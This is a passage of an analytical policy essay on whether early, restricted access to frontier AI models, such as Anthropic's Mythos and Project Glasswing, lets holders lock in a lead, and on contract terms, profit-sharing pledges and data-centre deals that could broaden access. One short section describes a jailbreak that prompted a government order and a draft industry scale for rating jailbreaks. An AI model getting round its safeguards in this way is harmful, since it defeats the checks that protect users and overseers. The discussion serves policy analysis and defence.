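Finding a flaw doesn't keep a partner ahead once the flaw is repaired, because the repair protects every user of the software. But the partner might stay ahead if the repair is slow. For example, a bank with early access might find a flaw in payment software that its competitors also use. It could protect its own systems that day, while its competitors wait months for the supplier's repair. Until then, anyone who knows about the flaw could also use it to attack others.

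Security companies among the partners have the best chance of a lasting commercial gain. From August they could work with Anthropic to build Mythos 5 into the products they sell, and their customers might stay with them after competitors get the same model. Other companies can apply to do the same, but Anthropic has to approve each product, and it doesn't yet accept products that let customers instruct the model directly. Anthropic has published figures on flaws but not on sales, so it isn't clear whether any partner has taken customers from a rival this way.

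The head start may also have been less valuable than it looked. According to State of AI, the security firm Aisle reproduced Mythos Preview's discoveries with older, cheaper public models. If so, outsiders could have found many of the same flaws without joining the list, and the partners' advantage was mainly having an AI that could write working exploits on its own.

### Who kept access during the shutdown

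The June order didn't cut off every early partner. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, relying on a Bloomberg report, reported that Cisco and the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos still had Mythos Preview. ENISA had an invitation to join Glasswing but learned after the order that it would not get access.

The Next Web concluded that the pattern of access followed the export rule and not merit. Nationality may therefore explain what early access seems to: Cisco and Dragos are American, and ENISA is European. By Anthropic's account, the order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so partners who had the older Preview could keep it, while public customers had no comparable older model to go back to.

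The return of Mythos 5 helps to separate the two explanations. Foreign Glasswing partners had also joined early, but they were still waiting after American organisations got the model back. For Mythos 5, at least, being American mattered more than being early. This fits the lock-in argument only loosely, since it suggests that a partner's access depended on its government as much as on when it joined.

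The Next Web also found it unclear how Anthropic decided who kept the Preview and objected that a private company was making case-by-case decisions about a tool that matters to national security. The verification programme has since published its criteria, though Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The order also restricted Anthropic's internal use, which most rules don't cover. It barred the company's foreign employees from the two models but, as Anthropic described it, did not bar American employees, so the company could keep using models it couldn't sell.

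### What the government gained

The argument's last premise is that early holders can resist attempts to take back what they have gained. The June order is good evidence that a leading developer can't yet resist the government in this way. The government acted without a court or a new law, and a company that strongly disagreed complied within hours. But the order took access away from people. Broadening access would require making a developer serve customers it had turned down, or share a model it kept for its own staff, and the order is no evidence that a government could do either.

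The government also used the episode to get earlier access for itself. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that the department could bring the controls back. Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

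These promises fit President Trump's executive order of 2 June, under which developers can offer the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The framework is voluntary, but a developer whose newest products disappeared overnight has a strong reason to take part. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. A nineteen-day intervention thus helped the government secure early access to models that didn't exist yet. This may be the clearest example in the case of turning a temporary advantage into a lasting one.

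Early partners have begun to write rules as well. After the shutdown Anthropic started to draft a shared scale for rating jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A jailbreak would score higher if it:

- gave the user abilities beyond those of existing tools
- worked for many kinds of attack
- took little effort to turn into a real attack
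- was easy for others to find

By Anthropic's account, the bypass that led to the June order would score low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same things. Such a scale would have classed the incident as minor. That may well be the right judgment, and the partners have invited others to join. But the companies drafting the standard also have the model, and the standard could influence when a government takes it away from them.

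### Whether Anthropic pulled ahead

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. By May, according to *Cut Off*, Anthropic's closest competitor, OpenAI, already had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cybersecurity model that was reportedly about as capable, and had limited it to selected users through an initiative called Daybreak.

Competition usually pushes developers to sell their best models, but for a while two competitors with similar models both kept theirs restricted. One likely reason is that either developer would have been blamed for a disaster that the other had avoided. Security concerns also limited the release of OpenAI's more general models. Lawfare reports that OpenAI at first restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so the choice of its early customers became a government concern too.

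Anthropic's own test results from November show a close contest. On one programming test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5%, between Fable 5.1 at 56.3% and Fable 5.2 at 69.9%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%. If Anthropic's early use of Mythos had set off a strong loop of self-improvement, one would expect Anthropic to have a clearer lead after seven months. The close results fit either a weak loop or equally strong loops at all three companies.

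Glasswing was also a poor test of whether a customer's lead can grow by itself. The partners used the model to look for flaws in software, which gave them no obvious way to obtain a better model later. Google, which builds its own models, might have had such a way, but Anthropic gave partners the Preview for defensive security work, not AI research.

Investors haven't yet punished Anthropic for holding back. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares, which had started trading on the Nasdaq earlier in November, opened about 7% higher after Amodei announced the delay to its next model. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been relieved that no accident had caused the delay. But if shareholders don't mind, a developer can more easily keep its models from the public for longer.

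### Leicht's forecast

Anton Leicht published *Cut Off* in May, before Fable 5, the executive order and the shutdown. He forecast a staggered release that starts with US security agencies and ends with limited products for the public.

Much of this came true quickly. Within weeks, the executive order put the government ahead of trusted partners. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. The October tiers require identity checks, and the higher ones also require background checks on staff. The August product, which lets customers see Mythos's findings but not instruct it, offers almost exactly the limited access he described.

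Leicht also expected a chip shortage to limit access. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge separately until it had more capacity. When the model returned in July, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for one week, after which they had to pay extra.

Leicht was wrong about the order in which people would get access. Ordinary developers could connect Fable 5 directly to their own software from 9 June, four months before vetted security workers could apply for Mythos. Anthropic mostly restricted types of request instead of types of customer, so a start-up could use Fable 5 for almost anything except the few subjects that Anthropic considered dangerous. Leicht had expected start-ups without lawyers and lobbyists to end up with only a chatbot.

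The choice of method matters for lock-in because restricting access by customer puts those who get a model last behind at everything, while restricting it by request puts users behind only on the blocked subjects, such as biology research. But screening requests depends on classifiers that work, and Anthropic stopped general releases in November to let its safeguards catch up. If it keeps giving new models to vetted users during the pause, access will look more like Leicht's forecast than it did in the summer.

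### Arguments over the restriction

The programmer Willison (2026) defended the April decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noting Anthropic's argument that the whole software industry needed time to prepare. When the government stepped in two months later, he called its order "nuts". These views, which Anthropic also held, are compatible, since a developer can have good reasons to delay its own release while a government may overreact to a minor bypass.

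Leicht accepted that the security concerns were real but thought the outcome was bad. He argued that keeping frontier models from start-ups holds back innovation, and that countries without access could become poorer and less safe than those with it. He blamed chip shortages and security risks more than Anthropic's motives, so he called for more data centres and better defences against attack. He also proposed that US allies offer cheap energy to American data centres in return for guaranteed access. ENISA was refused access a few weeks later, an early example of what he feared.

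Defenders and critics disagree mainly about whether the head start bought enough safety to justify the advantage it gave to large American companies. Anthropic's own figures weaken the case for so small a group. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools, but by then it had admitted only about 200, at most a fifth of one per cent of them. But its partners were already finding flaws faster than anyone could repair them, so wider access to the same model wouldn't necessarily have led to more repairs. The main shortage seems to have been software maintainers' time. Anthropic's $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, and the $35 million in credits that it added in August, address that shortage more directly than admitting more organisations would.

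### What a few months at ordinary speed can't show

The release of Fable 5 after nine weeks should change few people's minds about a rapid takeoff. The argument concerns much faster progress than in 2026, so someone who believes it would also have expected a public version fairly soon. Suppose a reader gives the argument even odds and thinks a public version within a year was 80% likely if the argument is right and 95% likely if it is wrong. The release then lowers the reader's confidence only from 50% to about 46%.

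The same nine-week wait would leave the public much further behind in a takeoff. With task length doubling every 129 days, the wait left the public behind by a factor of about 1.4. If progress were ten times faster, that factor would be about 30. Anthropic spent the nine weeks improving its safeguards, and that work might not also go ten times faster.

Cybersecurity is also an unusually favourable case for the view that gains will spread, because fixes are easy to share. Anthropic's biology programme, which gives selected researchers fewer restrictions, would be a better test because a drug company can patent what it finds.

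The case also leaves out most of what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which it was using before April. Outsiders know much more about the partners' access than about how much the model sped up work on its successors. Because the argument is strongest for developers, even a full account of Glasswing would leave out the actor most likely to lock in a lead.

The case does show how a temporary restriction can repeat itself, even when AI progresses at an ordinary speed. Seven months after the partners' head start began, thousands of flaws reported to maintainers still had no recorded repair, and stronger models were already arriving. Anthropic could release Fable 5 because it relied on classifiers instead of waiting for the repairs. If progress were faster, each new model could arrive before either the repairs or the classifiers for the previous one were ready, and a cautious developer would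 have a good reason to restrict every model in turn.

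## Terms of access that leave room to broaden it

If a developer has good reasons to restrict each new model, the terms of the restriction decide how easily anyone can loosen it later.

### The case for a small first group

A developer that releases a strong new model to everyone at once also gives it to criminals, so Project Glasswing started with defenders. *Cut Off* expects defenders to deal with software flaws fairly quickly but to need some weeks longer for biological risks.

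Limiting access to a small group also makes the model harder to steal or copy. Every extra data centre that holds the weights is another place to steal them from, and many countries outside the United States have hardly begun to think about securing theirs. Copying a model through distillation requires extensive, nearly unrestricted access to it. If competitors could copy each model within six months, the developer would have only that long to earn back its research costs.

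Leicht used a related argument against US allies building an open model that closely follows the frontier. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if such a model stayed four months behind, American defenders would have only four months to prepare for each dangerous new capability before terrorists and hostile states had it too.

These reasons are strongest at the start. Suppose defenders repair half of the remaining serious flaws each month, capability doubles every two months, and outsiders get nothing new in the meantime. After three months, the defenders have repaired 88% of the flaws, and their newest model is 2.8 times as capable as the one outsiders have. After three more months, they have repaired another 11% of the original flaws, and their newest model is 8 times as capable.

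But if defenders fixed only a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, more than half would remain after six months, and opening access would be much more dangerous. Nobody knows the repair rate when the contract starts, so the terms should let people change the access plan once they learn it.

### How long access lasts and how it ends

A contract that officially runs for years can let either party leave much sooner. According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), the start-up Reflection, which builds open-source AI, agreed to pay SpaceXAI $150 million a month for computing power from July 2026 through 2029. The full term would total $6.3 billion, but after the first three months either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

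Short notice periods in contracts can help or hurt those who are behind. A developer that can end an exclusive contract with 90 days' notice can soon serve other customers. But Reflection is itself behind, and its supplier could take away its chips just as quickly. The best terms for broadening access would let a developer add customers at short notice but require longer notice to drop them.

If capability doubled every two months, it would grow almost threefold during a 90-day access contract and 64-fold during a one-year contract. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. They want this point to alert decision-makers, but a contract could also use it to trigger shorter terms.

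If early access lapses by default, its holders have to make the case for keeping it. Automatic renewal instead leaves people without access, who are hard to organise, to persuade someone to end it. A known end date also weakens the transitional gains trap, since no investor will pay for years of privileged access that the contract rules out.

Broadening access later doesn't take back what early users have already gained, but a contract can make them share some of it. For example, a developer could require early users to publish the flaws they fixed and how they check the model's work. Competitors would then get this know-how without having to work it out themselves. It would be much harder to make a bank hand over the customers it won through early access.

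### What the holders may do

An exclusive contract stops the developer from broadening access even when it wants to. Such contracts do end, but the developer may have to give the early partner lasting benefits in return. It can avoid this by never granting exclusivity. The law firm Cravath (2026) describes Microsoft as "formerly" the exclusive partner of OpenAI. Nolan (2025) reported that when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft kept most of what it valued in the partnership and secured a large equity stake.

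The most important permitted use is building further AI, because it is the most likely to make a lead reinforce itself. If only 20 firms may use a model for AI research, they can pull ahead of everyone else, and if only the developer may, it can pull ahead of those firms too. A restriction on this use weakens that feedback loop only if it covers the developer's own staff as well as its customers.

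Developers also have trouble telling AI research from ordinary programming. A list of permitted purposes is easier to enforce than a ban on one purpose, because a request to speed up a training program plainly falls outside a contract for scanning a hospital's software. Such a list suits a cybersecurity model, but it would make a general-purpose model much less useful.

A developer can let those with early access sell services that use the model but forbid them to sell their place on the access list. The services spread the model's benefits, whereas selling a place would only pass the privilege to a buyer who will fight to keep it. If the model is dangerous, the developer may need to approve each service.

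A developer can also admit newcomers but give them very little access. If 20 early firms have reserved 90% of the developer's capacity and 200 newcomers share the rest, each early firm gets 4.5% and each newcomer 0.05%, a 90-fold difference. To avoid this, the developer could set aside a share for newcomers or shrink the reservations as more firms join.

Countries face the same problem. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* compares an AI exporter to an oil cartel, which can reduce supply and blame technical limits. Customers can't stockpile AI to protect themselves. *Cut Off* also raises the possibility that Washington will give American firms first claim on American AI. Foreign customers could then have formally equal rights but get only what is left over, so a useful guarantee has to specify how much AI they will get.

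### Who decides and who can check

*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A government can weigh security risks that a developer doesn't know about, but it may also use access as a bargaining chip. *Cut Off* points out that the administration has threatened to withhold intelligence to win trade negotiations.

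If each developer decides who gets access to its models, a firm that Anthropic turns down can still apply to OpenAI, but if one office decides for all developers, one refusal shuts the firm out everywhere. However, separate decisions also let a criminal keep applying until a developer grants access by mistake, so a government might reasonably set a common minimum standard. Firms that already have access shouldn't take part in the decision, because they gain when their competitors are refused.

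If access is limited to a named list, every addition needs a new decision. Published criteria let any firm apply, but they can be just as restrictive, for example if applicants need a year's experience with the previous model. Criteria about risk, such as how well a firm protects its systems and what it plans to do, are harder to abuse, though they still favour large firms, as compliance costs generally do. Slow decisions are also a problem, since a three-month review would last through almost a threefold improvement at the pace above.

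Outsiders need to see the terms of access before they can object to them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records of the US military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. But publishing the names of everyone who holds a dangerous model would show thieves where to look. A developer could publish the terms, the criteria and the reasons for each renewal, and show the names only to an auditor.

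| Term | Feeds the first holders' lead | Leaves room to broaden access | Cost of leaving room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Several years, however fast AI improves | Short terms, shorter still if progress speeds up | Users invest less in learning the model |
| Expiry | Renews unless someone objects | Lapses unless someone publishes a reason to renew | Access may open before it is safe |
| Exclusivity | The developer promises to serve nobody else | The developer can add customers at any time | Early partners pay less |
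| Permitted uses | Only the holders or the developer may use the model to build better AI | The same rule on AI research for developer and customers | Slower research, or more rivals able to do it |
| Resale | Holders may sell their places but not services | Holders may sell services but not their places | More people can reach a risky model indirectly |
| Quantity | Early holders reserve most of the capacity | A share set aside for newcomers | Some capacity may stand idle |
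| Who decides | The holders, or one office without appeal | Several deciders, none of them holders | Criminals get several chances |
| Admission | A named list, or experience that only insiders have | Published risk criteria and a deadline for decisions | Vetting takes staff and money |
| Publicity | Secret terms | Published terms, criteria and reasons | Some information helps thieves |

Developers and governments can change these terms most easily before they sign, and Sytsma's simulations also favoured responding early.

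### Two contracts over one year

Suppose a developer gives 20 firms its newest model and every later version, and capability doubles every two months. Everyone else uses public models that are six months behind, so they start with an eighth of the capability.

The exclusive contract renews by default, stops the developer from giving anyone else access, and lets the 20 firms use the model for AI research. If this research puts them one month further ahead every quarter, the public will be ten months behind by the end of the year, a 32-fold gap.

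The 90-day contract expires unless a published risk test justifies renewal. It also admits any firm that meets stated criteria, and it doesn't allow AI research. If the developer takes a month to check each applicant, a firm that qualifies has the same model as the original 20 after that month. For a firm that doesn't qualify, the delay depends on the test. If each version is safe enough to release after 90 days, the firm is always three months behind. If every test justifies renewal, it stays six months behind, like the rest of the public.

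| Months after signing | Exclusive contract, any outsider | 90-day contract, outsider who qualifies | 90-day contract, outsider who doesn't qualify, each version opens after 90 days | 90-day contract, outsider who doesn't qualify, every test justifies renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8-fold gap | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 (no gap) | 2.8 | 8 |
| 6 | 16 | 1 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 12 | 32 | 1 | 2.8 | 8 |

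The contracts would differ much less if capability grew more slowly. If it doubled once a year, with the same delays, the gap under the exclusive contract would be 1.8-fold at the end of the year. An outsider who didn't qualify under the 90-day contract would face a 1.2-fold or 1.4-fold gap, depending on the test.

The 90-day contract would also give more firms access. If 50 more firms qualified each quarter, 220 would have the model by the end of the year, compared with 20 under the exclusive contract. A regulator that then wanted to broaden access would have to break the exclusive contract, against the opposition of 20 firms that had built their businesses around it. Under the 90-day contract, it could wait for a term to lapse. The newcomers might come to want strict criteria themselves, though each would have less to lose than one of the 20 with exclusive access.

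The weak point of the 90-day contract is its test for opening access. If the test requires defenders to have repaired every flaw they reported, access may never open, since thousands of Glasswing's reported flaws had no recorded repair after seven months. If it requires safeguards to block dangerous requests, access could open within weeks, as it did with Fable 5. A developer that profits from a restriction could choose the stricter test, but it would have to do so publicly.

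Under either contract, the 20 firms keep any patents or customers they win before others get access. Neither contract limits the developer, whose own staff may be months ahead of all 20 firms.

### Deals that depend on not knowing who will win

Contracts like these bind holders who already have something to lose. Fin Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) argues that some agreements are possible only before anyone knows who the holders will be. Moorhouse compares these agreements to insurance, which a homeowner can buy only before lightning strikes the house.

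Suppose two powers are in a winner-takes-all race, and the weaker has a 20% chance of winning. Suppose also that each values its outcome at the square root of its share, so that the first tenth of the world's resources is worth more to it than the last. A guaranteed 20% share is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, to the weaker side, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.20. A guaranteed 4% would be worth as much to it as the gamble. The stronger side also gains from a guaranteed split, because a certain 80% is worth about 0.89 to it, while an 80% chance of everything is worth 0.80.

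The stronger side would accept any guaranteed share above 64%, and the weaker side any share above 4%. Together they need 68%, which leaves 32% to bargain over. This surplus shrinks as the race becomes more one-sided, but more slowly in Moorhouse's own example, where the winner gets 10,000 units, the loser keeps 1, and every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same amount.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Surplus with square-root values | Surplus in Moorhouse's example |
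|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% of everything | 98% |
| 90% | 18% | 60% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 37% |
| 99% | 2% | 9% |

Both sides should therefore expect to lose by waiting. If the odds are even today and will be 90 to 10 in either direction next year, the surplus from a deal with square-root values falls from 50% to 18%. Moorhouse shows that the stronger side has a reason to hold out for better terms, but that the weaker side can offer it a larger share to sign now and still gain.

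The argument depends on both sides disliking risk. Someone who values a 20% chance of everything as much as a guaranteed 20% share gains nothing from the deal. Governments and the people who run companies probably dislike the risk of losing everything, but an investor who owns shares in all the leading developers is already protected against it. The argument also assumes that both sides agree on the odds, but each may think it is more likely to win.

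Moorhouse accepts that early deals have serious drawbacks because people would make very large decisions before they understood them, perhaps based on moral mistakes. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth, and most people, short of money and unfamiliar with shares, quickly sold theirs for very little. Moorhouse suggests letting people commit only a limited part of their future resources, perhaps 10%, and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when people made them.

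A deal between two powers also guarantees nothing to anyone else. Smaller countries can sometimes play rivals off against each other, and might lose that ability if the rivals agreed to share.

Enforcement is the hardest problem. A side that becomes confident of winning can break its promise, and sanctions or a bad reputation won't deter it if it is about to control most of the world's resources. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that stronger parties have often broken such deals.

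Moorhouse considers several remedies:

- The two sides could grow in step and answer small violations in kind. This works only if each can see what the other is building and no single violation can be decisive, and the most important technologies may be easy to develop in secret.
- Each could hand some authority to AI systems that would punish violations automatically, even by its own side. The other side would have to check that these systems worked as described.
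- They could jointly build an AI-run force to uphold the deal, or merge some functions, as European countries merged their trade policies.
- They could sign for a limited period and renegotiate, as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed after 30 years. But the stronger side would get better terms at renegotiation, and both might race to be stronger by then.

Moorhouse is unsure whether any of this would hold but is more hopeful than not. No pair of great powers has made such a deal.

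Two developers could make a smaller promise about access by agreeing, before either knows which will lead, that the leader will sell the other its best model within 60 days of finishing it. The follower would notice if it got no model, but it would have more trouble noticing if the leader kept a better one for its own staff.

### Promises to share the profits

Another kind of early promise covers money instead of access. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The obligation works like an income tax, with brackets that depend on the company's profit as a share of world output:

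- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output
- 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%
- 20% of profits between 1% and 10%
- 50% of anything above that

World output is a little over $100 trillion, so a company would owe nothing on roughly its first $100 billion of annual profit. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in a year when world output is $268 trillion. It owes $24 billion in the 1% bracket and $464 billion in the 20% bracket, which together are about a tenth of its profit.

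Signing early is cheap because the company is still unlikely to earn such profits, and Moorhouse's deals have to be early for the same reason. With a 1% chance of ever earning them, the company had an expected cost in 2019 of about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. At a 50% chance, the expected cost would be over $32 billion, which managers would find much harder to justify. US courts generally judge a company's gifts by what its managers knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked reasonable then and later earned him over $5.3 billion.

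The clause might also make the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race in which a company that has pledged part of the prize has less to gain from winning, and so less reason to take risks to win. A company loses more by signing if it dislikes the causes that would receive the money.

A company could break the clause by moving profits where the formula doesn't count them, or by refusing to pay. It could be sued if the contract gave somebody that right, but a company making trillions could afford a long lawsuit. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the clause probably can't stop deliberate defiance by itself. No AI company appears to have signed such a clause.

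OpenAI once had something similar. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns and assigned any profit above the cap to its nonprofit parent. It replaced the cap with ordinary shares when it restructured in 2025, which required the approval of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in return. One obliges directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions about safety and security. OpenAI's foundation also pledged $25 billion to health and to helping society cope with AI. OpenAI had to make concessions to break its original promise because officials with legal power had to agree.

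Newer proposals would give the public shares instead of a claim on future profits. OpenAI has suggested that AI companies donate shares to a public wealth fund, and Fortune (2026) reported industry estimates of 1% to 5% of each company. The Next Web (2026) calculated that a 5% holding in OpenAI would be worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American, at the $852 billion valuation from the company's March funding round. Senator Sanders filed a bill in June that would put 50% of the voting shares of US AI companies into a fund. According to Tom's Hardware, his office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough for an annual dividend of $1,000 per person.

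In July, the Free Press Journal reported that the government and OpenAI hadn't agreed on final terms. In *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, Scott Stanford compared all these proposals to shots on goal that never score.

Shares would be harder to take back than a promise, because the public would own them before the profits arrived, though a later government could sell them. A 5% holding would pay dividends but wouldn't give anyone access to a model. Half of a company's votes might let the public's representatives decide who could use its best model, but companies are much less likely to volunteer for that.

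### Data centres in return for access

Countries that host data centres have something to withhold if a developer cuts off their access. MacAskill and Moorhouse want frontier access kept open to many parties, and data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that countries hosting data centres will help decide who controls AI and how people use it.

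A host controls the building and its electricity but not the model. The developer can put its next model elsewhere, and the US government can forbid the developer to send the weights abroad. The host could still seize the chips and run an open-weight model on them, but that would scare off future investors. The proposal also conflicts with the case for narrow access, since keeping the weights at more sites gives thieves more targets.

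No treaty requires countries to spread data centres or share access, but companies are placing data centres in more countries for their own reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced the first site abroad for Stargate, the company's data-centre programme. In September 2026, Queensland's premier said that Anthropic would use a new digital park there, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says*. DealStreetAsia's *Nvidia-backed Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre capacity* reports a contract between OpenAI and Firmus, an Australian company, for two Malaysian sites. A country that hosts such a site has no right to the best models unless a contract grants one.

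Leicht wants countries that host data centers to offer cheap or guaranteed power in exchange for the developer's promise to sell them every model it sells on the US market. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that no deal yet included such a promise. The United Arab Emirates had struggled just to get permission to import chips, and the negotiations in Norway came before anyone worried much about access.

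If the developer broke the promise, the host could cut off power to the data centre, making it useless. This penalty might remain fairly strong in a takeoff, because a data centre becomes more valuable as models improve, as long as chips stay scarce. The host would suffer too, since it might lose computing power that its own economy used.

The US government could also break the deal by restricting exports. Leicht argues that the companies would then lobby for an exemption, to avoid defaulting on their contracts and losing their foreign data centres. He prefers contracts with companies to agreements with Washington because unrelated disputes can upset those agreements. For example, a US–UK technology deal that included data centres stalled after the United States brought up food safety standards in the negotiations.

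Leicht's interviewer, Tom Reed, doubted that companies could resist the government when it mattered most. Anthropic complied with the June order within hours, which supports Reed's doubt. Leicht replied that the suspension of Fable 5 didn't violate equal access, because Americans had lost the model too. He accepts that data centres alone won't secure access to restricted models like those in Glasswing. For these, a host country's firms would also have to meet security standards that Washington would probably set, including limits on ties to China. The guarantee of equal access is therefore weakest for the models that developers have the best reasons to restrict.

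A country that waited for a takeoff before offering a data centre site would have nothing to bargain with until most of the takeoff had passed. Leicht thinks a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. If capability doubled every two months, models would improve between 512-fold and 4,096-fold in that time.

*Import Imperatives* recommends that a country not depend on one promise for its protection. The country should be able to switch between developers in case prices rise. It should buy from data centres in several places, and have some of its own, in case supply is reduced. It should also run its most sensitive systems on secure domestic machines and keep a slightly weaker model available from a close ally in case it is cut off completely.

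Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the only way to be certain of access is to build a frontier model. He estimated that a group of allied countries would need about $500 billion over four years to do so, and doubted that any treasury would pay its share.
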